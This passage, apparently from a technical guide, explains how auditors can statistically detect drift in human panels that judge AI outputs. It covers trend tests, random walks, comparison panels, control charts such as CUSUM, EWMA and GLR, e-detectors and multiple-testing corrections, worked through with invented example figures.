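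When each round is compared with the first, the difference keeps growing. After four years the same drift is 3.8 standard errors from zero, and a single planned comparison with the first round would detect it about 96% of the time. An auditor who has made only quarterly comparisons can get the same result by adding them, as long as the raters and cases have stayed the same. The sum equals the last round minus the first, because each round in between is added once and subtracted once.

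Baselines can move without anyone deciding to change them. A manager might retrain raters each year to match the panel's most recent majority verdicts, or replace the reference answers with newer ones. Either step keeps raters close to one another and to the previous year's standard, while the standard itself drifts over the years.

A fixed baseline can be unrepresentative. If the first round happened during a scandal about medical AI, for example, the panel may have been unusually strict that month, which would make every later round look lenient. Averaging several baseline rounds reduces this risk. Averaging four also lowers the standard error of a comparison with one later round from 2.1 to about 1.7 points, provided the panel was not already drifting.

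The auditor may also have to replace cases that go out of date. If the raters judge the old and new sets in the same round, the auditor can add the shift measured on the new set to the shift already measured on the old one. Without this shared round, the auditor could not separate a change in the raters from a difference between the cases. Round shocks and raters' moods in the shared round cancel, but each new set adds its own sampling error. Using four sets in four years would raise the standard error of the full comparison from 2.1 to about 2.7 points, a modest increase for keeping a connection to the original standard.

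### When the panel wanders

The calculation of 10 rounds depends on errors being independent, so that a panel that is unusually lenient one quarter tends to return to its usual level the next. But the panel might stay lenient if its raters discuss a difficult output, settle on a precedent and keep following it. Another discussion months later could move them again, in either direction.

An extreme version of this is a random walk, in which each round starts where the last one ended and adds a random step. Suppose the steps average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The table shows the typical size of the change after different numbers of intervals between rounds.

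| Intervals | Independent errors (s = 1.5) | Random walk (steps of 1.5) | Steady drift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 36 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 18.0 |

A panel that wanders with no tendency to drift is typically as far from its starting point after nine intervals as a panel that drifts half a point a round. If an auditor applied the trend test to 10 rounds of such wandering, still using s = 1.5, the test would signal a trend about 54% of the time.

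To test for a steady drift on top of a random walk, the auditor has to look at the steps. Their average over n intervals has a standard error of 1.5/√n. Setting 2.8 of these standard errors equal to the drift gives the number of intervals needed:

*n = (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 71*

At four rounds a year, that is almost 18 years. More frequent rounds would not shorten the wait. Monthly rounds would triple the number of steps, but the drift and variance of each step would be a third as large, so the audit would still take almost 18 years. If the errors are independent, however, monthly rounds could detect the drift in 19 months instead of 27, though this would require twice as many rounds.

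Intermediate cases are probably more realistic. For example, a shock might fade over several months, so that on average half of one round's error carries over into the next. The trend test on 10 rounds would then have a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

Wandering is still a real change in a panel's verdicts. If a panel wanders 4.5 points towards leniency, a model trained on its verdicts will learn from the more lenient standard. Comparing the first and last rounds can show that this has happened, but it would take 71 intervals to show that something keeps pushing the panel in one direction and that it will therefore probably go further.

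Larger panels reduce random drift in the average verdict only if raters drift independently. If 20 raters each drifted independently by 5 points a quarter, their average would still move by about 1.1 points a quarter, and with 80 raters it would move half as much.

### Telling wandering from independent errors

The correlation between successive round-to-round changes helps distinguish independent errors from a random walk. If errors are independent, an unusually lenient round produces a rise followed by a fall, so successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. In a pure random walk, each step is unrelated to the one before, so the correlation is zero. A steady drift adds the same amount to every change, so it does not affect the correlation.

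Ten rounds give only nine changes, and a correlation estimated from nine changes has a standard error of about 0.33. A random walk and independent errors would give correlations only 1.5 standard errors apart. By a rough calculation, an auditor would need about 27 rounds, or six and a half years, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a random walk when the errors are independent. A mixture of the two would be even harder to identify because its correlation lies between theirs.

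The auditor can also check whether changes over longer periods are larger, as they are in the random-walk column of the table. But 10 rounds contain only two separate periods of four intervals and one of nine, so this check is no more decisive.

With few rounds, auditors mostly have to assume which of the two models is right. An auditor who reports a significant trend after two or three years should also say how the result would change if the panel's standards wander randomly. An auditor who saw 4.5 points of movement over 10 rounds could fairly report that the verdicts had moved, but could not rule out that the direction was due to chance.

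### Adding a comparison panel

The experiments with unethical proposals and with sad and happy faces both had comparison groups. Without these groups, the researchers could not have been sure that the change in the mix, or the AI, caused the shift in judgments.

An auditor can compare the overseers with a second panel of people who have the same training but do not review AI outputs in their daily work. Both panels judge the same fixed cases in the same weeks. In each round, the auditor subtracts the comparison panel's approval rate from the overseers' rate, then fits a line to the differences across rounds. The subtraction removes the effect of a news story that shifts both rates equally.

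The second panel has sampling error too, and subtracting adds the two variances:

*variance with one panel = sampling variance + shock variance = 1.06² + 1.06² ≈ 2.25*

*variance of the difference = sampling variance + sampling variance = 1.06² + 1.06² ≈ 2.25*

In the example the two results are equal, so the auditor has doubled the judging and still needs 10 rounds. A second panel of the same size improves precision only if the shared shocks are larger than its sampling error.

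| Standard deviation of round shock | Rounds needed with one panel | Rounds needed with a comparison panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 1.06 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 |

The figures assume a drift of 0.5 points a round among the overseers, none in the comparison panel, and a known s. They slightly understate how much the second panel helps. If news about a particular case affects both panels in the same way, that part of the sampling error cancels as well, and the standard deviation of the difference falls from 1.5 to about 1.3 points.

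Splitting the existing raters into two groups of 10 would avoid the extra cost but would raise the standard deviation of the difference to about 2 points. The split would be better than a single panel of 20 only if the round shocks were larger than about 1.7 points.

The benefit is much greater if the panels wander together. Suppose public opinion about AI follows a random walk with steps of 1.5 points and moves both panels equally. Subtracting one panel's results from the other's removes the wandering, and the audit needs 10 rounds instead of 71 intervals. But if each panel wanders separately, perhaps because each develops its own precedents, the difference between them wanders more than either one, and the audit needs about twice as many intervals as it would with one panel. Preventing members of the same panel from discussing cases with each other would reduce this risk.

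A comparison panel also changes what the test measures. If AI outputs spread through society and make everyone more lenient at the same rate, the overseers' verdicts drift while the difference between the panels stays at zero. The overseers' own trend is still the result that shows whether their verdicts have changed. The difference between the panels helps show whether their work with AI caused the change, but it is convincing only if the auditor assigned people to the panels at random, because people who choose to review AI outputs for a living may already have been changing differently.

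Few people may remain unexposed to AI for long. If the comparison panel used AI enough outside work to drift at half the overseers' rate, the gap between the panels would grow by 0.25 points a round. Detecting that growth would take 16 rounds instead of 10.

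## Control charts and change-point detection

The trend test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the auditor applies it once, after a number of rounds fixed in advance. An auditor worried about drift will want to check the results every quarter, but each extra check raises the overall probability of a false alarm.

The statistician Klim McPherson calculated the size of this effect for clinical trials in 1974. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes one of his examples, in which researchers test accumulating data ten times at the 5% level. If there is no real effect, they have a nearly 20% chance of finding a significant result at least once. The chance would be about 40% with ten independent tests, but it is lower here because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones.

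Requiring a p-value below 1.07% at every look brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%, but it raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.55. A final test that alone had 80% power at the old threshold has only about 60% at the new one. McPherson also wanted researchers to write the number and timing of the looks into the trial's protocol.

This correction works for a trial with a planned end. An audit of overseers may continue for as long as the developer needs them, and a test with a fixed threshold will eventually give a false alarm if it is repeated indefinitely. Manufacturers have the same problem when they monitor a production line. They use control charts and judge each chart by its average run length, the mean number of rounds before it signals. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change.

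### Three control charts

All three charts below start by measuring how far the panel's approval rate is from the baseline:

*z = (approval rate − baseline) / s*

Here s is the standard deviation of one round's error, about 1.5 percentage points in the example audit once round shocks are included. For now, we assume that the auditor knows the baseline and s exactly and that errors in different rounds are independent.

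The Shewhart chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s, uses only the latest round. It signals when z is above 3 or below −3.

The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, keeps two running totals, one for each direction:

*upper total = max(0, previous upper total + z − k)*

*lower total = max(0, previous lower total − z − k)*

The chart signals when either total exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k in each round stops small chance errors from building up, and resetting negative totals to zero stops a long period without a shift from hiding a later one. Users usually set k to half the shift they most want to detect, so k = 0.5 tunes the chart to a shift of one standard deviation, or 1.5 points.

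The EWMA chart, short for exponentially weighted moving average, gives recent rounds more weight than old ones:

*E = λz + (1 − λ) × previous E*

With λ = 0.2, the latest round has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%. A common limit for this version is ±0.99.

The table applies the charts to ten rounds of invented data, with a baseline of 60%. Both running totals and E start at zero.

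| Round | Approval rate | z | Upper total | Lower total | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 60.9% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 59.1% | −0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 61.5% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 61.2% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 60.6% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 62.7% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 62.1% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 63.3% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0 | 1.05 |
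| 10 | 63.0% | 2.0 | 6.1 | 0 | 1.24 |

In round 7, for example, the upper total is 0.7 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 2.0. With the common threshold of h = 5, the CUSUM signals in round 10, one round after the EWMA. The Shewhart chart never signals, because no single round is three standard deviations from the baseline.

### How long the charts take

The Shewhart chart's average run length is 1 divided by the probability that z falls outside the limits in a given round. If nothing has changed, that probability is 0.27%, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or 370 rounds. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the probability is about 2.3% and the average run length is 44 rounds.

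The CUSUM's totals depend on earlier rounds, so its run length is harder to calculate. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average for one of the two totals:

*average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)*

Here Δ is the shift minus k, both in standard deviations, and b is h + 1.166. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and no change, the formula gives an average of about 938 rounds before a false alarm in a given direction, or 469 before one in either direction. More exact calculations put the second figure at 465. After a shift of one standard deviation, the chart takes about 10 rounds on average to signal.

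The next table gives standard values for the common settings. Each shift happens at once and then lasts.

| Shift | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 rounds | 465 | 500 |
| 0.75 points | 155 | 38 | 42 |
| 1.5 points | 44 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 3 points | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 4.5 points | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Charts that combine past observations with the current one, such as the CUSUM, detect small shifts much sooner than the Shewhart chart, which is slightly faster for large shifts. Running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together covers both cases but produces more false alarms.

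With four rounds a year, the Shewhart chart would take an average of 11 years to detect a shift of 1.5 points, and the CUSUM would take 2.6 years. The Shewhart chart would give a false alarm about once every 93 years, and the CUSUM about once every 116. In a factory that takes a sample every hour, a Shewhart chart with the same limits would give a false alarm about once every 370 samples, or just over two weeks.

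This makes the manufacturing thresholds look far too strict for an audit. But over a period of four years, the Shewhart chart has about a 4% chance of giving a false alarm, which is close to the conventional 5%. The CUSUM with h = 5 is stricter than that, and an auditor could lower its threshold:

| CUSUM threshold | Average time between false alarms | Chance of a false alarm in four years | Average wait after a 1.5-point shift |
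|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 10 years | About 25% | 1.4 years |
| 4 | 42 years | About 5% | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 116 years | Under 2% | 2.6 years |

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If the developer would retrain its overseers or discard their recent verdicts, a false alarm would waste a lot of work, and a threshold of 4 or 5 makes sense. If the auditor would only run an extra round a month later, 2.6 may be better. If that round must be at least one standard deviation from the baseline in the same direction to confirm the alarm, only about 16% of false alarms would be confirmed, so confirmed false alarms would be more than 60 years apart. A real shift of 3 points would be confirmed about 84% of the time.

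The run lengths in these tables assume that the change is already present in the first monitored round. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, warn that this assumption can make bad charts look good. The progressive mean chart, for example, averages all the rounds since monitoring began, so it detects a change quickly if the change is there at the start but very slowly if it comes later.

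An auditor could easily build a chart that is slow to detect late drift, simply by plotting the average of all rounds so far. Suppose the panel stays at the baseline for 12 rounds and then becomes 1.5 points more lenient. After four more rounds, the average of all 16 has moved by about 0.4 points, which is one standard error. The average of the last four has moved by 1.5 points, which is two standard errors. Overseers may well start to drift years after an audit begins, so the chart needs to discount old rounds, as the CUSUM and the EWMA do.

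### Charts for gradual change

The first table of run lengths covers sudden shifts, but the main worry about overseers is slow drift. For decades, researchers have compared how control charts perform under a steady trend. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) covers the Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts, and a Shewhart chart with runs rules, which add signals for patterns such as eight rounds in a row on the same side of the baseline. Runs rules help detect small changes but cause more false alarms. With one popular set of four rules, the average run length when nothing has changed falls from 370 rounds to about 92.

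For the example audit, the average waits under a steady drift are roughly as follows:

| Drift per round | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 7.5 rounds | 6 to 7 rounds |
| 0.15 points | 18 rounds | 13 to 14 rounds |

The CUSUM still detects drift faster, but by much less than the factor of four for a sudden shift of 1.5 points. Drift keeps growing, so even a crude chart soon detects it. By the time the CUSUM signals, the panel has typically moved by a little over 3 points under the faster drift and about 2 points under the slower one.

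These waits are shorter than the ten rounds the trend test needed to detect a half-point drift. Most of the difference comes from assuming a known baseline, whereas the trend test has to estimate its starting level from the same ten rounds. With a known baseline, the trend test would need only six rounds.

A CUSUM can also be tuned to smaller changes. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, it gives a false alarm about as often as the Shewhart chart and detects a lasting shift of 0.75 points in about 29 rounds, compared with 38 for the usual settings. But it takes about one round longer than the usual settings to detect a shift of 1.5 points. The auditor therefore has to guess the size of the change in advance, even though drift varies in size.

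A generalized likelihood ratio chart, or GLR chart, avoids this guess. After every round, it considers each possible starting point for the change and finds the change that best fits the data from then on. For a linear drift that begins after round τ, the best-fitting slope is:

*slope = Σ (t − τ)z / Σ (t − τ)²*

The sums run over the rounds after τ. The slope divided by its standard error, 1/√Σ(t − τ)², measures how strongly the data support a drift starting at τ. The chart signals when the largest of these ratios across the candidate values of τ passes a limit.

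The table applies this to the ten invented rounds.

| Drift begins after round | Best-fitting drift per round | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 points | 3.72 |
| 3 | 0.48 points | 3.82 |
| 5 | 0.74 points | 3.64 |
| 6 | 0.96 points | 3.51 |
| 7 | 1.26 points | 3.15 |

The best fit is a drift of about half a point a round that began after round 3. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation, lists these estimates among the chart's main advantages because they are available as soon as it signals. Another advantage is that the user has to choose only the limit. In the dissertation's comparison, when the change is a linear drift, the drift version detects it faster than a GLR chart designed for sudden shifts and dates it more accurately over a wide range of drift speeds.

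The CUSUM gives a simpler estimate of when a change began. Its upper total was last at zero in round 3, which also suggests the change began just after that round. The average rise over the next seven rounds was about 2.1 points.

Both methods agree on the date here, but neither is precise. By a rough likelihood calculation, the drift could have begun at any point up to round 6, at a rate of 0.3 to 1.0 points a round. A sudden shift of 2.8 points after round 6 fits almost as well, at 3.70 standard errors. The data are only about 1.6 times as likely under the best drift as under the best sudden shift. An auditor could not tell from these rounds whether, for instance, the change began when the developer introduced a new AI assistant in round 5.

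An auditor who estimates the size of a change at the moment of the alarm is also likely to overestimate it, because charts tend to signal when chance errors point in the same direction as the drift. Later rounds, which played no part in the alarm, give a fairer estimate.

Some changes build up and then level off, as might happen if a lenient precedent spreads through a panel. *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts* (Han and Tsung, 2005) simulated changes that settle at a steady level, using charts with a false alarm every 870 observations on average. One change began at 0.5 standard deviations and settled at 0.625. The CUSUM detected it after 24 observations on average, and a GLR chart after 29. When the change was six times as large, the GLR chart was slightly faster, at 2.0 observations against 2.4. The CUSUM took 128 observations to detect a change that began at one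 standard deviation and faded to a quarter of one.

Han and Tsung also proved that the GLR chart is the fastest of their charts for almost every steady level if false alarms are rare enough. The first result above shows that one false alarm in 870 observations is not rare enough. A quarterly audit would take more than 200 years to make 870 observations, so the theorem is a poor guide to which chart an auditor should choose.

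### What the CUSUM is optimal for

The CUSUM has stronger theoretical support than any other chart, but for a narrower problem. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, summarise the two main results. Gary Lorden showed that, among all rules with at least a given average run length when nothing changes, the CUSUM has the smallest worst-case expected delay in the limit where false alarms become very rare. The worst case combines the least favourable time for the change with the least favourable data before it. George Moustakides later proved that the CUSUM minimises this delay exactly at any false-alarm rate.

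For rare false alarms, the delay is approximately:

*delay ≈ log(average run length without a change) / D*

Here log is the natural logarithm, and D measures how much information each round gives about the change. For normally distributed errors, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. For a shift of 1.5 points in the example audit, D is 0.5, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 rounds to the delay. For a shift half as large, it adds about 18 rounds.

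Both results require independent observations that follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. Under drift, no single distribution holds after the change, because the average differs in every round. If the auditor doesn't know the speed of the drift, those averages are also unknown. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1.5 points is optimal for that shift but may be far from optimal for a drift of 0.1 points a round.

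Liang and Tartakovsky's work with Veeravalli covers changes that continue to develop. They add up the information from each round after the change and ask when the total reaches the logarithm of the average run length. If the panel drifts by δ standard deviations a round, the information after n rounds is about δ²n³/6, so the delay is roughly:

*n ≈ (6 × log(average run length without a change) / δ²)^(1/3)*

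With false alarms 465 rounds apart, this gives a wait of about 7 rounds for a drift of 0.5 points and 15 for a drift of 0.15 points, close to the CUSUM's waits above. Halving the speed of a drift makes the wait about 60% longer, while halving the size of a sudden shift quadruples it.

When the speed of the change is unknown, a GLR chart that searches only a limited window of recent observations achieves the shortest possible detection delay in the limit of rare false alarms. Liang and colleagues assume that the distribution before the change is known and constant. The guarantee also fails if the panel returns to its old standard too quickly, because the later rounds then add too little information.

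### Charts that need no model of the noise

To set a control limit, an auditor normally needs to know how approval rates behave when nothing has changed. A factory can learn this from thousands of earlier measurements. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) gives a method that guarantees an average run length without such measurements.

The e-detector can be understood as a gambler's total wealth, M, over a series of bets. Before each round, the gambler receives one dollar and bets it, along with any earlier winnings, that the panel has become more lenient. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so on average M is at most the number of dollars received. The auditor signals a change when M reaches a threshold A.

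If nothing has changed, the expected wealth when the alarm sounds is at most the expected number of rounds until then, which is the average run length. The wealth at the alarm is at least A, so the average run length is at least A. In a quarterly audit, setting A to 40 keeps false alarms at least ten years apart on average.

For approval rates between 0 and 1, one way to place the bets is:

*M = (previous M + 1) × (1 + λ(x/m − 1))*

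Here x is the approval rate in the new round, m is the highest average rate that the auditor would still count as no change, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the wealth that is bet. The calculation does not use the standard deviation of the errors or their distribution. In practice, Shin and his co-authors average several e-detectors with different values of λ, because the best λ depends on the size of the change.

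They tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's results from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that the team's chance of winning each game was at most 49% before the change, though it could vary from game to game, and they looked for a rise above 51%. With false alarms at least 1,000 games apart on average, the e-detector signalled during the 2014–15 season, after star player LeBron James had returned. On the team's scoring margins, an e-detector that added up all the bets signalled in March 2015. A version that used only the most successful bet, with the same threshold, did not signal until February 2016.

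E-detectors can add little delay compared with a CUSUM given the new chance of a positive result in advance. In a simulation by Shin and colleagues, that chance rose from 50% to 60%, and false alarms were about 500 observations apart. The CUSUM had the smallest worst-case average delay, 91 observations. A GLR chart had the largest, 124, and the e-detectors fell in between. However, the simulated observations were independent, and each was a single yes-or-no result.

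In an audit, the 4,000 verdicts in a round share the same round shock, so betting on each one separately would cause false alarms. The auditor can instead bet on one approval rate per round, but this makes the e-detector slow. Suppose the baseline is 60%, m is 62%, and the auditor assumes the rate will always stay between 50% and 70%. When that range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, m becomes 0.6. If the panel moves to 65%, x becomes 0.75, and the largest allowed bet multiplies the wealth by 0.75/0.6, or 1.25.

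If the change comes at the start, M rises to 1.25, 2.8, 4.8 and so on, and passes 40 in the tenth round. After a long quiet period at 60%, M would already be close to 5, and the alarm would take seven rounds. A CUSUM with about the same false-alarm rate would usually detect a 5-point shift in one or two rounds. The test based on M is slower because it assumes only that the rate stays within a range. An auditor who also assumes a limit on the size of typical errors can place larger bets and recover much of the lost speed.

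The method still assumes that, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the expected approval rate in the next one is no higher than m. If half of each round's error carries over, a round that is 4 points too lenient raises the next round's expected rate to 2 points above the baseline. The auditor then has to set m high enough to allow for this, which makes a real drift harder to detect.

### When the auditor does not know the baseline

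The run lengths above assume that the baseline is known exactly. In practice, an auditor has to estimate it, perhaps from the first four rounds. That estimate would have a standard error of 1.5/√4, or 0.75 points, and any error in it would have the same effect on the chart as a lasting shift.

In the table of run lengths, the CUSUM with h = 5 gives a false alarm after 465 rounds on average if the baseline is correct, but after only 38 if the baseline is wrong by 0.75 points. The chance of a false alarm within four years rises from under 2% to about 25%. The Shewhart chart is less sensitive to small shifts, so the same error affects it less, reducing its average from 370 rounds to 155.

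Adding baseline rounds reduces the standard error slowly. With 16 rounds, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and an error of that size reduces the CUSUM's average run length to about 140 rounds. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 points would require 100 baseline rounds, which would take 25 years.

An error in s can do as much harm. Ten rounds narrow s only to a range of about 1.0 to 2.9 points. If the auditor uses 1.5 points and the true value is 2, the Shewhart chart's limits sit at 2.25 standard deviations instead of 3, and false alarms come every 41 rounds on average instead of every 370.

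The auditor can avoid these false alarms by treating the baseline as unknown and comparing the rounds before and after each possible change. But with four baseline rounds, the standard error of this comparison is at least 0.75 points, so the minimum detectable shift cannot fall below about 2.1 points, however many later rounds there are.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, extend e-detectors to this problem. Their method takes each constant level at which the panel might have been all along and adds up the evidence against it from every possible starting round. It signals only when the total is high even for the level that fits best. The auditor doesn't have to specify the baseline, the size of the change or its direction.

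In one simulation, the average moved by one standard deviation after 500 observations, with false alarms at least 1,000 observations apart. The new method took 17.3 observations on average to detect the change. An earlier method that also treats the averages before and after the change as unknown took 28.5, and the theoretical benchmark for rare false alarms is 13.8. For a shift of two standard deviations, the new method took 5.2 observations and the earlier one 6.3, with a benchmark of 3.5.

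Those 500 observations before the change would take a quarterly audit 125 years. With few early rounds, a panel that has changed looks almost the same as one that has always been at the new level. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit for any method that keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm below α, whatever level the panel started at:

*chance of ever signalling ≤ (rounds before the change × D + log 2) / log(1/α)*

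If the errors are normal, D in this formula again equals half the square of the shift in standard deviations. Suppose the panel becomes 1.5 points more lenient after four rounds and the auditor wants a lifetime false-alarm chance of at most 1%. The chance that any such method detects the change is then at most (4 × 0.5 + 0.69)/4.61, or about 58%, however many rounds follow. For a 3-point shift the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

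This is a good reason to run several rounds early, before overseers have had much time to drift. Four rounds in the first two months would be more useful than four spread over the first year, provided they are far enough apart for raters to forget their answers and for round shocks to fade.

### When errors carry over between rounds

When errors carry over from one round to the next, the CUSUM adds them up as though they were independent evidence. By a rough calculation, if half of each round's error carries over, the average run length of the CUSUM with h = 5 falls from 465 rounds to a few dozen. The Shewhart chart is affected much less because it doesn't add rounds together.

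Han and Tsung describe a common remedy, which is to fit a model that predicts each observation from the earlier ones and then chart the prediction errors. These errors are approximately uncorrelated if the model is right. In the example, the auditor would predict that half of the last round's distance from the baseline will remain in the next round.

This restores the false-alarm rate but hides part of the shift. When the panel first becomes 1.5 points more lenient, the prediction error rises by the full 1.5 points. From the next round on, the model's predictions include half of the shift, so the error is only 0.75 points higher than before. The CUSUM would then take more than 25 rounds on average to detect the shift, or over six years, compared with 10 rounds if the errors were independent.

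The auditor also has to estimate how much of the error carries over, and ten rounds are too few to do that well. Saha and Ramdas give a version of their method that estimates this kind of dependence as results arrive, but only for yes-or-no results where each depends on the one before. If a panel's standards follow a random walk, any of these charts will eventually signal, even without a steady drift.

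## Drift confined to a few types of case

The tests and charts so far track only the panel's approval rate across all 200 cases. But overseers may change their minds about just one kind of output. Someone who reads fluent medical answers every day might become more lenient about medical advice while staying as strict as before about political persuasion. The overall rate averages that change with the unchanged verdicts on other cases.

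### How an average hides a shift

The formula for the variance of a mean change applies to one case type in the example audit if that type's 20 cases replace the full 200:

*0.0025/20 + 0.01/20 + 0.1875/400 ≈ 0.000125 + 0.000500 + 0.000469 = 0.001094*

The square root gives a standard error of 3.3 points for one type, compared with 1.5 points for the whole audit.

If raters become 12 points more lenient about medical advice and change in no other way, the 400 repeated verdicts on medical cases would typically include 64 flips towards acceptable and 16 towards unacceptable. This large change raises the overall approval rate by only 1.2 points, or 0.8 standard errors. The overall test would detect it about 13% of the time, compared with a false alarm rate of 5%.

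The auditor could instead test each type separately. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold. A common correction, explained below, raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. The medical shift is 3.6 standard errors from zero, so the separate tests detect it about 80% of the time.

| Shift in one type | Shift in the overall rate | Power of the overall test | Power of ten corrected tests |
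|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0.8 points | About 8% | About 35% |
| 12 points | 1.2 points | About 13% | About 80% |

The separate tests are still not very sensitive, with a minimum detectable shift of about 12 points in one type. The overall test would need a shift of 42 points in that type to reach the same power.

Shifts in opposite directions are even harder to detect with the overall test. If raters become 12 points more lenient about medical advice and 12 points stricter about political persuasion, the overall rate does not change, so the overall test signals only at its false-alarm rate of 5%. At least one of the separate tests signals about 96% of the time, or nearly 60% of the time if the shifts are 8 points in each direction.

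Round shocks make separate tests less reliable, because a shock that makes raters more lenient about everything raises all ten results. The auditor can remove such a shock by subtracting the average change in the other nine types from the change in each type. This also removes any general change in a rater's leniency, and the standard error stays at about 3.3 points. The subtraction hides drift that affects every type equally, so the auditor still needs the overall test. It also doesn't remove shocks that affect only one type, such as a scandal about medical AI.

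### Correcting for ten tests

Ten tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Three well-known corrections deal with this, and the invented results below show how they differ. The other six types have measured shifts of 3.1 points or less in either direction.

| Case type | Measured shift | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
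|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | +11.2 | 0.0007 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Political persuasion | −9.2 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| Legal advice | +8.3 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| Financial advice | −4.9 | 0.14 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, here ten, so each p-value must be below 0.005. Only medical advice meets this threshold. The correction keeps the chance of one or more false alarms, known as the family-wise error rate, at or below 5%. This holds even if the results for different types are related, because the probability that at least one of ten events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

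Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10. If the p-value is within that limit, the method flags that type and compares the next smallest with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Here it flags medical advice and political persuasion. Like Bonferroni, Holm's method keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% or less, and it never flags fewer types, so it is the better choice for naming the types that have changed. But it flags nothing unless the smallest p-value is within the Bonferroni limit, so the two methods always agree on whether to raise an alarm.

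The Benjamini-Hochberg method sets each type's limit at 0.005 times its rank in the list. It flags the last type in the list whose p-value is below its limit, along with every type above it, which here adds legal advice. The method controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flagged types that have not really changed, counting an audit with no flags as zero. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

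When nothing has changed, every flag is false, so Benjamini-Hochberg also raises a false alarm in at most 5% of audits. When some types have changed, it allows more false flags than Holm. That is acceptable if an alarm leads only to an investigation, and an auditor might then even accept a false discovery rate of 10%. For a costlier response, such as retraining overseers, Holm's stricter guarantee is worth the loss of power. Because the false discovery rate is an average over many audits, an auditor can infer little from it about whether a particular list of three flagged types contains a mistake.

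### Combining evidence across types

An auditor who first wants to know whether anything has changed can combine the ten results into one statistic, such as the mean shift, the largest shift with a Bonferroni limit, or the sum of squares. To compute the sum of squares, the auditor divides each type's shift by its standard error, squares the results and adds them. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel in the mean but not in the sum of squares, because squaring removes the sign.

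In the invented results, the mean shift is 0.67 points, less than half a standard error, so the mean gives no clear sign of drift. The sum of squares is 29.9, well above the threshold for significance at the 5% level. That threshold would be 18.3 if the types were independent, but about 18.8 is better here because the same raters judge every type.

Higher criticism, developed by the statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin, looks for too many small p-values. If nothing has changed, about 20% of the p-values should be below 0.2. With the N p-values in order from smallest to largest, the statistic is:

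*largest value, over n, of √N × (n/N − pₙ) / √(pₙ(1 − pₙ))*

Here pₙ is the n-th smallest p-value. The numerator compares the share of p-values at or below pₙ with the share expected by chance, and the denominator adjusts for how much that share varies. The statistic can respond to one tiny p-value or to several moderately small ones.

The table shows the approximate power of each statistic for four patterns of drift, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

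| Pattern of drift | Mean | Largest shift | Sum of squares | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type +12 points | 13% | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| One type +12, another −12 | 5% | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| All ten types +4.2 | 80% | 43% | 69% | 55% |
| Five types +4, five types −4 | 5% | 43% | 73% | 55% |

The mean has the most power when all types move together and is nearly useless otherwise. The largest shift has the most power when a single type changes. The sum of squares is never far below the best, and it is clearly the best when many types change in different directions. The power of higher criticism falls between that of the largest shift and the sum of squares, so with ten types it adds little to those two.

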